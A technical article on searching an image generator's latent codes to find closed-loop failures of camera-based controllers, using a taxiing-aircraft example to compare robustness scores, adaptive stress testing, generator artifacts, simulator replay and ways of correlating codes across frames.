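# Optimization algorithms for closed-loop failure search over generator latent codes

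## A camera controller in a loop with an image generator

Closed-loop failure search tests vehicles and robots that steer by camera. A neural network, the controller, turns each camera image into a steering or braking command, and the tester wants to know whether some sequence of images could lead the vehicle off its path or into an obstacle. Waiting for such a failure on a real runway or road is slow, and the failure may be rare. The tester instead replaces the camera with a second neural network, an image generator, and uses an optimization algorithm to search for generator inputs that make the simulated vehicle fail. Engineers also call this falsification, because one failing run refutes the claim that the system is safe.

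### Once round the loop

The loop begins with the state, written x_t: the few numbers that describe where the vehicle is at time step t, for instance its distance from the centreline and its heading. The state fixes the geometry of the view. It leaves open the light, the weather, the marks on the tarmac and whatever else differs between two photographs from the same spot. A second short vector, the latent code z_t, settles all of that. The generator G takes the state and the code and produces an image o_t. The controller C maps the image to a command u_t, and the dynamics f, which are ordinary equations of motion, turn the old state and the command into the new state:

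```
o_t     = G(x_t, z_t)
u_t     = C(o_t)
x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)
```

The new state goes back into the generator along the feedback path, so the next image depends on what the controller did with the last one. A rollout is one simulated run from a start state to failure or the time limit. Nothing in the three equations is random once the tester fixes the start state and the codes, so the same code sequence always gives the same rollout and an engineer can replay a failure frame by frame. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, write the state after k steps as a function of the start state and k successive environment variables. With a generator, codes replace those variables, and a failure search explores the resulting function.

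The codes usually have no labels. Most of the generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The code enters as random noise, and the generator learns to use it for whatever varies between images of the same state. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) pairs a small greyscale driving scene with a code of ten numbers, each between -1 and 1, meant to capture conditions such as lighting and road texture. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a box of such noise values corresponds to no clear range of real conditions. In the generator they trained on colour images of a road, the code is a single physical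 quantity, the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The same search algorithms apply to both kinds of code, but an engineer can do more with a sun altitude at which the controller fails than with ten unlabelled numbers.

### Codes instead of pixels

Searching over a generator's latent codes involves far fewer values than searching over the pixels directly. A run of 20 images of 8 by 16 pixels has 2,560 pixel values, while 20 two-number codes have 40. In the emergency-braking system that Cai and colleagues studied, each 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values and its code has four. The number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of values. For this reason, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which searched for pixel noise that would make a taxiing controller fail, reduced each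 frame's disturbance to one number.

A second problem with searching over pixels, which more computing power does not solve, is that most arrays of pixel values are not pictures of anything. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) note in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that it is hard even to define which 256 by 256 colour images a camera could produce. A pixel search can therefore return static that a camera would never record on a runway. A generator confines the search to images that resemble its training data, at least while the latent codes stay in the range it was trained on (how far to narrow that range is a question for the scoring of rollouts). However, Chakraborty and Bansal also warn that a failure found this way is only as trustworthy as the generator.

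A third option is to search over a simulator's scene settings. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) did this for a network from Boeing, varying six parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. This keeps the search small and its results easy to interpret, but the simulator must have a setting for every kind of variation that matters. A generator needs only images labeled with their states, which could in principle come from a real camera. However, the taxiing generator described below learned from flight simulator images, and in September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues still listed training on real camera data as future work.

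### Why single-image errors do not settle closed-loop safety

The effect of a controller's error depends on what happens next and where the vehicle is. Testing one image at a time and counting large errors would be simpler, but it would not capture either. An error can die out because the next image shows the vehicle off course and the controller corrects for it, or it can repeat in the same direction until the vehicle has left its lane. Existing tools can prove how far a network's output may move when the pixels of a given image change slightly, but Julian and colleagues point out that such a proof covers one input and one output, not what happens over many steps. To show why location matters, Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same misjudgment is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway.

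Cai and colleagues demonstrate this more cleanly with a braking system whose controller estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from an image and brakes accordingly. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 random simulations in each, with the controller acting 20 times a second. In 3,463 cells, at least one simulation ended in a collision. When they slowed the controller to 10 and then to 5 actions a second, the number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7% and 4.4%. They changed only the loop, not the vision network or the generator, so the network's errors on any given image stayed the same. The effect is small, but testing single images could not have revealed it.

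Image-level errors still matter. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the start states from which a taxiing aircraft would leave the runway, and this map closely resembled their map of the network's estimation errors. Failures and large errors both occurred when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and facing away from the centre, with little of the runway in view. Large errors there are dangerous because the aircraft has almost no room left.

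### The taxiing aircraft

The standard test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay near the centre of a runway. Julian and colleagues built the predecessor of its controller in 2020 for a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on the right wing that takes one picture a second. They crop the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each 200 by 360 pixel colour image, convert the rest to greyscale, divide it into 128 boxes and average the 16 brightest pixels in each box. They then shift the values so that the mean brightness is one half. The resulting 8 by 16 pixel image is enough for a small network to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never more than about one metre off centre after 20 seconds. The controller would have passed ordinary testing of this kind, but the search over pixel noise then found noise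 that drove the aircraft off the taxiway.

Sydney Katz and co-authors replaced the camera in 2021. They trained a conditional GAN, meaning a GAN that receives the state as an extra input, on 10,000 of these small X-Plane images. Its code has two numbers, each between -0.8 and 0.8, and covers what varies between frames at the same position and heading, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. They then trained a smaller network of 232,000 parameters to imitate the first, because verification tools could handle it more easily. With p for the distance from the centreline, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, the dynamics over a time step Δt are

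```
p' = p + v Δt sin θ
θ' = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ
φ  = -0.74 p̂ - 0.44 θ̂
```

where v is 5 m/s, L is the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and the hats mark the network's estimates. The motion advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, while the steering angle changes once a second and stays fixed in between.

The sources disagree about the units of the control law. Akinwande and colleagues list the heading in radians, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal, who use the same two gains, give it in degrees. It must be in degrees, because the law gives a steering angle of 7.4 for an aircraft 10 m off centre and pointing straight ahead, which is a moderate turn of the wheel in degrees but more than a full revolution in radians. The older control law of Julian and colleagues, which uses headings in degrees, also has nearly the same ratio of position gain to heading gain (1.9 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 here).

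Katz and co-authors verified this system rather than searching it for failures, though they named failure search as a possible further use of the generator. Verification requires a proof that covers every code in the allowed box at every step. They split the states into 128 by 128 cells and computed, for each cell, bounds on where the aircraft could go next. Cai and colleagues later repeated the analysis with tighter bounds. They found with both methods that aircraft starting within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline end up close to it, whatever the codes. Such proofs take a lot of computation. Their tighter method took 3,955 machine-hours on the taxiing system, compared with 51 for a looser version. A rollout takes a few seconds of computation at most, and a search can stop at the first failure, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

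### A running example

The original taxiing system would make a poor example for comparing searches, since from a centred start there is probably no failure to find. The running example is a simplification of it, small enough to check by hand. The position p is in metres, the heading h is in degrees, and each step lasts one second:

```
p' = p + 0.0873 h
h' = 0.56 h - 0.74 (p + 5z)
```

In the first line, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s with heading h travels 5 sin h metres sideways in one second, which for small angles is 0.0873 metres per degree. In the second line, v/L equals one, so a steering angle of one degree turns the aircraft by about one degree in a second. Adding the control law to the old heading leaves 0.56h and the position term. The code z is one number between -0.8 and 0.8, and it shifts the estimated position by 5 metres per unit. That figure is an assumption, not a measurement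 of the taxiing generator. The aircraft starts at p = h = 0 and fails if it goes more than 3.5 m off centre within 20 steps.

This example replaces the image generator and vision network with one error term, which is the same wherever the aircraft is. It also assumes a perfect heading estimate, and its line at 3.5 m is much tighter than the 10 m that marks the runway's edge in the original. But it keeps the loop, which is enough to show how much the order of errors matters. Each of the following code sequences starts with the worst error the example allows, a position estimate that is wrong by 4 m.

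| Codes over 20 steps | Furthest from centre | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 once, then 0 | 0.48 m | no |
| 0.8 and -0.8 in turn | 0.32 m | no |
| 0.8 throughout | 4.04 m | yes, at step 11 |

With the code held at 0.8 at every step, the controller steers to correct an offset that does not exist. As the aircraft drifts, its true position increasingly cancels the error in the estimate, and the controller steers less. The drift ends near p = -4, where the estimate is zero. No other code sequence can push the aircraft further within 20 steps, so failures exist only in a corner of the search space, where nearly all the codes that affect the outcome are large and have the same sign.

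Random sampling would hardly ever land in that corner if it drew a fresh code every second, because the position after 20 steps would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 m, putting the failure line five standard deviations away. On other systems random sampling does very well, and any more sophisticated method has to beat it. In the greyscale version of the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe, so the plain random simulations of Cai and colleagues had missed only one unsafe cell. But those simulations also varied the starting distance and speed, which probably decide most collisions, and the codes could vary by only 0.01 in either direction. In the running example the start is fixed, so the outcome depends entirely on the codes.

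### Five ways to search

The methods below all use a robustness score, a number for the whole rollout that is negative if the rollout broke the safety requirement and otherwise measures how close it came to doing so. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next code sequence to try. Evolutionary search maintains a population of code sequences and, in each generation, keeps those with the lowest scores and alters or recombines them. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each batch, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored lowest. Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence one step at a time as a tree of code choices and runs most of its rollouts on the branches that look most promising. These four are black-box methods, which need only the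 scores. Gradient descent also needs access to the simulator's internals, because it differentiates back through the dynamics, the controller and the generator to compute how the score would change with each code. It then moves all the codes a little in the direction that lowers the score.

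## Scoring a rollout and ruling out generator errors

All five search methods minimize a single score, so what they find depends on how that score is defined. A poorly chosen score gives the search no direction or leads it to failures that exist only in the generator.

### The smallest margin over the run

Take the requirement that the aircraft always stay within L metres of the centreline. At time step t its margin is L - |p_t|, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. One step outside the limit is enough to break the requirement, so the robustness score is the smallest margin of the whole run:

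```
r = min over t of ( L - |p_t| )
```

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) treats the same quantity, the smallest signed distance to failure along a run, as a function of the start state. A failure search can instead keep the start state fixed and vary the code sequence.

In the running example, L is 3.5 m. Suppose the code is 0.6 at every step, which puts the position estimate 3 m off. The first command turns the aircraft by 0.74 × 3 = 2.22 degrees, which carries it 0.19 m to the side in one second. The rest of the run goes as follows.

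| Step | Distance from centre | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 3.50 m |
| 5 | 1.20 m | 2.30 m |
| 10 | 2.52 m | 0.98 m |
| 15 | 2.97 m | 0.53 m |
| 20 | 3.03 m | 0.47 m |

The smallest margin comes at the last step, so the score is 0.47. With a code of 0.5 throughout, the score is 0.97. Raising the code by 0.1 lowers the score by about half a metre, so these two runs are enough to suggest that a code of 0.7 will fail. A run with that code does fail, at step 17.

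A yes/no failure signal would be "no failure" for 0.5, for 0.6 and for codes of zero. Because the signal is the same in all three cases, it wouldn't guide the search toward larger codes, and the search would have to keep guessing until it found a failure by chance. Guessing works when failures are common, but they are too rare in the running example.

The minimum has weaknesses too. It depends on a single moment of the run, so codes that act after that moment do not affect it. When the codes alternate between 0.8 and -0.8, the aircraft is furthest out at step 4. Only the first three codes influence that position, and small changes to the other 17 do not change the score. If the simulator stops at the first failure, the minimum also doesn't show how bad the failure would have become, so a tester who wants the worst failure has to let the run continue. When every code is 0.8, the aircraft crosses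 the line at step 11 with a score of -0.05, but the score reaches -0.54 if the run continues to step 20.

### Severity against likelihood

The robustness score takes no account of how ordinary the codes are. Adaptive stress testing, which Julian and colleagues used in 2020 to search for pixel noise, looks for the most likely failure instead. It gives each run a reward, which the search tries to make as large as possible, and adds it up from these entries:

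```
log p(a_t)               for each step before the run ends
0                        at the end, if the run failed
-α - β × distance        at the end, if it did not fail
```

Here a_t is the disturbance at step t, which in a code search is the latent code, and p is its probability density. The densities of independent disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the sequence. A run that ends safely receives a fixed penalty α, plus β for each metre between the run and failure. Tree search ranks its branches by the total.

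The running example shows the effect of the two weights. Suppose its codes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The penalty per step is then almost zero for a code of zero (the table counts it as zero), 1.1 for a code of 0.6 and 2.0 for a code of 0.8.

| Code at every step | Log-likelihood | Distance left | Reward, α = 0, β = 1 | Reward, α = 100, β = 1 | Reward, α = 100, β = 20 |
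|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.50 m | -3.5 | -103.5 | -170.0 |
| 0.6 | -22.5 | 0.47 m | -23.0 | -123.0 | -131.9 |
| 0.8 | -22.0 | failed | -22.0 | -22.0 | -22.0 |

With the smallest weights, the run in which nothing happens gets the highest reward. Raising α to 100 gives the failure the highest reward of the three runs, but the near miss at 0.6 still ranks below the harmless run. A search that starts from harmless codes and moves in small steps would therefore move away from the near miss instead of continuing to the failure. With β at 20, the reward rises all the way from zero to the failure.

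Julian and colleagues made both weights very large, so that the search finds a failure first and compares likelihoods afterwards. Among failures, severity does not affect the reward, because the final entry is zero however far the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The distance in their formula is also measured only at the end of the run, so an aircraft that swings out to 3.4 m and returns to the centre is treated as 3.5 m away from failure, even though its robustness score is 0.1.

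The most likely failure also need not be the one with the weakest noise. The log-likelihoods that Julian and colleagues report fit a normal distribution of noise strength with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under that distribution, each step adds -4.8 to the total log-likelihood at noise strength 0.028 and -8.9 at 0.040. Yet the failure they found with the stronger noise had the higher total, -98 against -126, because it took 11 steps instead of 26.

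The likelihood term is not useful for some generators. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) draws both numbers in its taxiing generator's latent code uniformly between -1 and 1. Every code has the same log-likelihood, -1.39, so the term only counts steps, which favours early failures. A tester can use the plain robustness score with such a generator and lose little.

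### Why the score has to come from the closed loop

In the running example, the vision network's estimation error does not distinguish the failing run, with codes of 0.8 throughout, from the harmless one with alternating codes, because the position estimate is 4 m off in every frame of both. Using this error as the score would take less compute, though, since it needs one image and no simulation.

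In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues compared two ways of labelling failures on a full taxiing network with images from X-Plane. They first trained a neural network to predict the start states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds, and labelled the images from those states as failures. They then relabelled images by whether the estimation error exceeded a threshold. The two sets of labels disagreed, because the aircraft recovered from some states with large errors and left the runway from others with small errors. Moving the threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 did not remove the disagreement. They also tried using the spread between the estimates of five separately trained copies of the vision network, which did no better. The copies agreed on a wrong estimate in some dangerous states and disagreed in safe states near the middle of the state space.

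This evidence consists of overlaid maps and example runs, without a count of how many labels differ, and the failure labels come from a trained approximation. Estimation error is still a fair guide to the dangerous regions, as Chakraborty and Bansal's 2022 maps suggested. But it is a poor objective to optimize, because the largest error may occur where the aircraft stays on the runway.

### When the search finds the generator's faults

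A closed-loop score brings a different risk, because an optimizer returns the code sequence with the lowest score, whatever the cause. Some codes may produce smeared or broken images unlike any the controller was trained on, and the controller may respond to them erratically. Random sampling produces such images only as often as they naturally occur, but an optimizer moves towards them because they score low, and a stronger optimizer reaches them sooner.

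Katz and colleagues ran into this problem while proving safety, not searching for failures. Their first verification results led them to images with visible artifacts, which the generator often produced for codes near the edge of the range. They cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the square of possible codes. To check that the cut had not removed realistic images, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce, where a distance of one equals changing a single pixel from white to black. The cut made little difference to these distances. Because this check only measures from real images to generated ones, it shows that the remaining codes still cover the training data. A failure search needs every remaining code to give a realistic image, which the check does not test.

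The limit on the latent codes can also determine whether any failure exists. In the running example, codes of up to 1 can push the aircraft 5.05 m off centre, and codes of up to 0.8 can push it 4.04 m. With a limit of 0.69, the worst case is 3.49 m, so no failure exists. A tester should therefore report the code range along with the failures.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what narrowing the range does to a search, though for image classifiers and not for controllers. They did not cut off the edge but pulled each code w towards the average code w̄:

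```
w' = w̄ + ψ (w - w̄),   0 < ψ ≤ 1
```

For codes spread uniformly between -1 and 1 around an average of zero, ψ = 0.8 gives the same range as the cut by Katz and colleagues. (The generators in the 2026 study apply the formula to an intermediate code, which they compute from the random input.)

The study used small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each image, the search blended its code with the code of a rival class and looked for the smallest amount of blending that changed the classifier's answer. It collected 25 cases for each setting of ψ. Two people who did not know the setting then judged whether each resulting image was still a valid example of its original class. If it was not, the classifier had made no mistake. The table gives the number of valid cases out of 25, followed by what the study calls the fault rate.

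| Images | No regularization | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 (2.2%) | 20 (4.4%) | 17 (3.8%) |
| Clothing | 23 (5.3%) | 24 (6.1%) | 25 (4.8%) |
| Everyday objects | 13 (4.7%) | 17 (10.7%) | 16 (13.5%) |

Without regularization, 14 of the 25 apparent failures on digits were errors in the generated image, compared with five at ψ = 0.6. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 13 to 17 valid failures on everyday objects could well be. The fault rate is the number of valid cases divided by the number of random codes tried, so it measures the yield of the search and gives no separate evidence about the classifier's weaknesses. The valid images also became less varied, with the average visual difference between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152 on digits and from 0.424 to 0.383 on objects.

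Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each code, stopping once the image passed an automatic check. On digits, this yielded 15 valid cases from 161 codes, compared with 20 from 455 at ψ = 0.6. On everyday objects, it yielded 13 valid cases from 255 codes, hardly better than no regularization.

A closed-loop search has to meet a stricter standard because one bad frame can spoil a run. If each frame had a 95% chance of being realistic, and the frames were independent, only 36% of 20-frame runs would be realistic throughout. Frames with similar codes are not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but it can't be estimated from the 2026 study, which didn't test sequences.

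### How far generated runs drift from real ones

Even realistic images can mislead if they are slightly wrong in the same direction at every step. Katz and colleagues checked for this in 2021 by running their controller from nine start positions, once on simulator images and once on generated ones. The two sets of paths looked alike, but Katz and colleagues did not quantify the difference.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, compared controller runs on real rendered images with runs on generated ones, using the same start state for each pair. They tested three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum. For each pair, they summed the differences across the state variables at each step and took the largest sum as the gap. They then sorted the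 gaps from k pairs in ascending order and took the one at position 0.95(k + 1), rounded up. Conformal prediction guarantees that the gap of a new pair from the same distribution stays below this value with a probability of at least 95%.

They compared a conditional GAN with a generator that has no latent code and computes the image from the state alone. Training also penalizes the second generator whenever the controller gives a different command for the generated image than for the real one.

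| Generator | Cart and pole | Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| No code, without command penalty | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| No code, with command penalty | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

These large differences do not show that latent codes are a mistake. In all three tasks the real image depends only on the state, so the code has nothing to represent, and any variation it causes is an error. Real pictures of a runway, however, vary even at the same position and heading. Geng and colleagues concede that their model may struggle with large variations in lighting, which is the kind of variation codes are meant to supply. Without codes, a failure search could also vary only the start state. A tester who needs codes can still use the command penalty and, most importantly, measure the gap.

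The gap determines how clear a failure has to be. If generated and real positions can differ by 0.2 m, a score of -0.05 is weak evidence of failure, and a score of -0.54 is much stronger. But allowing for such a margin can leave many true results unconfirmed. When Geng and colleagues added theirs to their safety proofs, the share of successful start regions that they could confirm fell from 96% to 94% for the car, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum and from 85% to 13% for the cart and pole. They attribute the cart and pole result to how small deviations grow in that system, which fits the earlier finding on the runway that small estimation errors can end in failure.

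The 95% also applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the measured ones. A run returned by an optimizer needs its own check, because the optimizer does not draw its codes at random and may have found one of the few runs in which the generator is badly wrong.

### Replaying a failure in the reference simulator

The most direct check is to rebuild the failure in the reference simulator, which supplied the generator's training images, and see whether the vehicle fails again. The simulator must start from the same state and use the same controller and time step. It must also show a scene that gives the controller the same images, which is difficult when the codes have no labels. If the code is the altitude of the sun, the tester can set that altitude directly. The codes of the taxiing generator mostly stand for the aircraft's position along the runway, so the tester would scan positions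 along the runway at each state of the failing run and keep the picture closest to the generated one. This reverses the distance check of Katz and colleagues by going from a generated image to the nearest real one. The tester only needs to compare the 8 by 16 pixel images that reach the controller. Many different camera pictures shrink to the same small image, which makes a match easier to find.

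The matches must also be consistent from one frame to the next. An aircraft at 5 m/s moves about 5 m along the runway between pictures taken a second apart, so the position chosen for one frame largely determines the next. If the best matches for three successive frames lie at 310, 420 and 305 m, no real taxi run could produce the sequence, however realistic each image is.

Once the scene is set, the controller has to drive the aircraft again, because playing back the old steering commands would only repeat the old path. The new images will differ slightly from the generated ones, so the commands will differ too, and the aircraft may no longer leave the runway. Small changes in the scene can determine whether it does. When Julian and colleagues repeated their noise sequence from other starting points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted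 dashes reached the edge. Chakraborty and colleagues found a start state from which the aircraft left the runway in the morning, because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. A tester should therefore replay each failure in several scenes that match about equally well.

Chakraborty and colleagues report an average of six seconds per simulated run, so replaying 100 failures in ten scenes each would take less than two hours. The result to report is the share of matched failures that fail again. Neither Katz and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues give this figure, because both set out to prove properties rather than collect failures. A matched case that turns out safe suggests either a generator error or a failure so narrow that the ordinary gap between generated and real runs prevented it.

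Some failures will have no matching scene in the simulator. The image may be a generator error, or the simulator may lack a setting for something in it, such as a skid mark or a puddle. If the generator was trained only on that simulator's images, a generator error is more likely, because the simulator could draw everything in the training data. If the generator was trained on real camera images, the simulator may well lack the setting, and then only new recordings from a real camera can show which explanation is correct. Until then, the tester should count these cases separately from confirmed failures and false alarms.

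## How the latent code changes from one frame to the next

Before any optimizer starts, the tester has to decide how the latent codes of successive frames may relate, to avoid runs that no real vehicle could produce. This decision also determines how many numbers the optimizer has to find.

### Holding one code or choosing a new one at every step

The search space is smallest when the optimizer keeps one latent code for the whole run. The taxiing generator's code has two numbers, so the optimizer has to find only two, however long the run lasts. If each step gets its own code, a 20-step run requires 40 numbers. This larger space includes every run with a constant code, so it contains every failure in the smaller space, but those failures are much harder to find by chance there.

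In the running example, holding a code z for 20 steps pushes the aircraft 5.05 × |z| metres off centre. The aircraft therefore crosses the failure line at 3.5 m if |z| is greater than 0.693, and at the largest magnitude, 0.8, it crosses at step 11. If the tester draws held codes uniformly between -0.8 and 0.8, 13.4% of them fail, so finding the first failure takes seven or eight tries on average.

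With a fresh random code at every step, failures practically disappear. The position after 20 steps is a weighted sum of the codes, where z_0 is the first code of the run:

```
p_20 = -( 0.32 z_18 + 0.50 z_17 + 0.58 z_16 + 0.60 z_15 + 0.57 z_14 + ... )
```

The last code, z_19, is missing because a new heading needs one more step to move the aircraft. The weights shrink for older codes (0.30 for z_10, 0.07 for z_5) because the controller has had time to correct their effect. The weights sum to 5.05, which is why holding the same code across frames has such a large effect.

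Independent codes partly cancel. The standard deviation of the final position is that of a single uniform code, 0.8/√3 = 0.46, multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, 1.48. This gives 0.68 m, compared with 2.33 m for held codes. The loop averages the codes about as much as a plain mean of 12 codes would. A failure at the last step requires the weighted average of the codes to exceed 0.693, the same threshold as for a held code. Fewer than one in 100 million random sequences fails at any step, so a tester who drew only independent codes would conclude that the example is safe.

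### Limiting the change per step

A simple compromise is to let each number in the code change by at most δ from one step to the next. The search still has to choose 40 numbers (the first code and 19 changes), but each change now comes from a small interval. A code that stays constant satisfies any such limit, so the limit can't remove the failure at 0.8 as long as the first code is free.

The limit matters more when the run must start from a known scene. Suppose the first code in the running example must be zero. With δ = 0.1, the code needs eight steps to reach 0.8, and the aircraft crosses the line at step 16 instead of step 11. With δ = 0.05, the aircraft gets no further than 3.22 m in 20 steps, so there is no failure to find. A tester who guesses δ may therefore be determining whether the search finds a failure.

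A hard limit also treats a change just inside it as perfectly ordinary and a change just outside it as impossible. A correlated random walk makes large changes unlikely instead:

```
z_{t+1} = r z_t + sqrt(1 - r^2) e_t
```

Here e_t is fresh standard normal noise, and r lies between 0 (independent codes) and 1 (a held code). The square root keeps the codes in the range that the generator was trained on. If z_t has variance 1, the first term contributes a variance of r² and the second 1 - r², for a total of 1. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so every code has a standard normal distribution. A plain walk, which adds noise of the same strength without first shrinking the old code, would spread out. At r = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44, and the plain walk would reach a standard deviation of 2.1 by the 20th code.

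Codes k steps apart have a correlation of r^k. At r = 0.9, the correlation halves about every six and a half steps.

The optimizer searches over the first code and the 19 noise terms, so there are still 40 numbers for a two-number code. The walk changes how unlikely a sustained push is. If the codes are independent, holding one number of the code two standard deviations from its mean for 20 steps lowers the log-likelihood by 40 compared with a run of zeros. In the walk with r = 0.9, the drop is only 4, because most of each code carries over and little new noise is needed to keep the number there. A search for the most likely failure will therefore tend toward different failures depending on r.

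The taxiing generator's codes are uniform within a box, not normal. A tester can run the walk on a normal variable y and convert each value:

```
z = 0.8 (2 Φ(y) - 1)
```

where Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below y. Each z is then uniform between -0.8 and 0.8, and neighbouring codes stay correlated (0.89 for r = 0.9). In the running example, the final position then has a standard deviation of 1.1 m at r = 0.5, 1.6 m at r = 0.8 and 1.9 m at r = 0.9.

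### Control points and the space between them

Control points reduce the number of values to search. The tester places, say, five codes along the run and interpolates the rest, so a two-number code needs only 10 numbers. Slow pushes are still possible, since setting all five points equal holds the code constant, but rapid flicker is not, because the code can change direction only at a control point.

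In the running example, with control points at steps 0, 5, 10, 15 and 19, random values at those points give a final position with a standard deviation of 1.4 m. About one random set in 1,200 leaves the aircraft beyond the line at step 20. This failure rate is much lower than with held codes but far higher than with independent codes.

The usual way to interpolate between codes a and b is a straight line, (1 - λ)a + λb, where λ runs from 0 to 1. For two independent standard normal codes, the variance along this line is (1 - λ)² + λ², which drops to one half at the midpoint. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) notes that the midpoint is therefore shorter than the endpoints by a factor of √2 on average.

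This shrinkage matters more when the code contains more numbers. A normal code with L numbers nearly always has a length close to √L when L is large. With 100 numbers, a typical code has length 10 and a typical midpoint has length 7.1. Fewer than one random code in 100,000 is that short, so the generator was almost never trained on one. With two numbers, 39% of random codes are shorter than a typical midpoint, so the shrinkage does little harm.

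*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) proposed spherical interpolation as the remedy for long codes. It moves along an arc instead of a line:

```
z(λ) = [ sin((1-λ)Ω) a + sin(λΩ) b ] / sin Ω
```

where Ω is the angle between a and b. In the 2016 comparison, images from the middle of the straight line were visibly weaker than those from the arc. If a and b have the same length, so do all codes between them. If their lengths differ, the arc can bulge beyond both, as *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) later noted, and image quality tends to suffer there too. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) adds that the arc preserves the normal distribution only in the limit of very long codes. Even a code of the right length is no guarantee of a realistic image, according to *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024).

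Spherical interpolation is the wrong choice for short codes in a box because an arc between two points in the box can leave it, while a straight line cannot. For example, the arc from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.8, -0.8) passes through (1.13, 0), which is outside even the original range of the taxiing generator.

*Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021) gives another correction, which divides the straight-line code by the square root of (1 - λ)² + λ². This restores the variance exactly if the endpoints are independent, but an optimizer does not choose its control points independently. If it sets two neighbouring points to 0.8, the corrected midpoint is again 1.13. The correction therefore suits random sampling better than search.

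### A fixed scene with a moving part

A code controls some things that hardly change during a 20-second run, such as the light, and others that do, such as the marks on the tarmac that come into view and pass. A tester can therefore split the code into a scene part, which stays fixed, and a varying part. If each part is one number, the search has 21 values when the varying part is free at each of the 20 steps, and six when it uses five control points.

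This requires a generator whose numbers separate the two kinds of variation, which ordinary GAN training does not guarantee. The alternative is to mix a fixed code s and a varying code v_t in every number:

```
z_t = sqrt(c) s + sqrt(1 - c) v_t
```

If s and v_t are standard normal, so is z_t. If the v_t are also independent of each other, the codes for any two frames have correlation c, however far apart the frames are, whereas in the random walk the correlation decreases as the frames get further apart. The search must choose two more numbers than with free codes, unless the tester also restricts v_t.

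The table lists the counts for a two-number code over 20 steps.

| Code sequence | Numbers to search |
|---|---|
| One code held for the run | 2 |
| One number held, the other set by five control points | 6 |
| Both numbers set by five control points | 10 |
| One number held, the other free at each step | 21 |
| Bounded changes, correlated walk or free codes | 40 |
| Fixed code mixed with free codes | 42 |

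Holding the whole code fixed gives the shortest search and the most failures in the running example, but it may be wrong for the actual taxiing generator. Katz and colleagues intended the generator's code to capture changes along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s must pass the dashes, but with a held code the same piece of dash stays in front of it while it moves sideways and turns.

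In the running example, suppose a dash and the gap after it take up 60 m, so the pattern repeats every 12 seconds, and the code swings smoothly from 0.8 to -0.8 and back in that time. The position error then changes sign every six seconds. Once the motion has settled, the aircraft weaves about 1.1 m to either side, well short of the failure line. The failure seen when holding the code at 0.8 would then be an artefact of the frozen dashes.

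The safety proofs of Katz and colleagues allow any latent code at every step, so they also cover impossible sequences, which only makes the proofs stronger. In a failure search, however, such sequences produce failures that no aircraft would meet.

### Setting the correlation from recorded video

The tester should estimate r from data, using a video labeled with the vehicle's state at each frame. For each frame, the tester finds the code whose generated image at that state is closest to the recorded image. Katz and colleagues used the same calculation to check how well their generator covered the training images, but r can't be estimated from those images because they came from randomly chosen states, not successive frames of one run.

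Once the fitted codes have been scaled to a mean of zero, the estimate is

```
r = ( sum of z_t z_{t+1} ) / ( sum of z_t^2 )
```

for each number in the code. The value belongs to the time between frames. A correlation of 0.99 between frames of a video at 30 frames per second corresponds to 0.99^30 = 0.74 for a controller that acts once a second.

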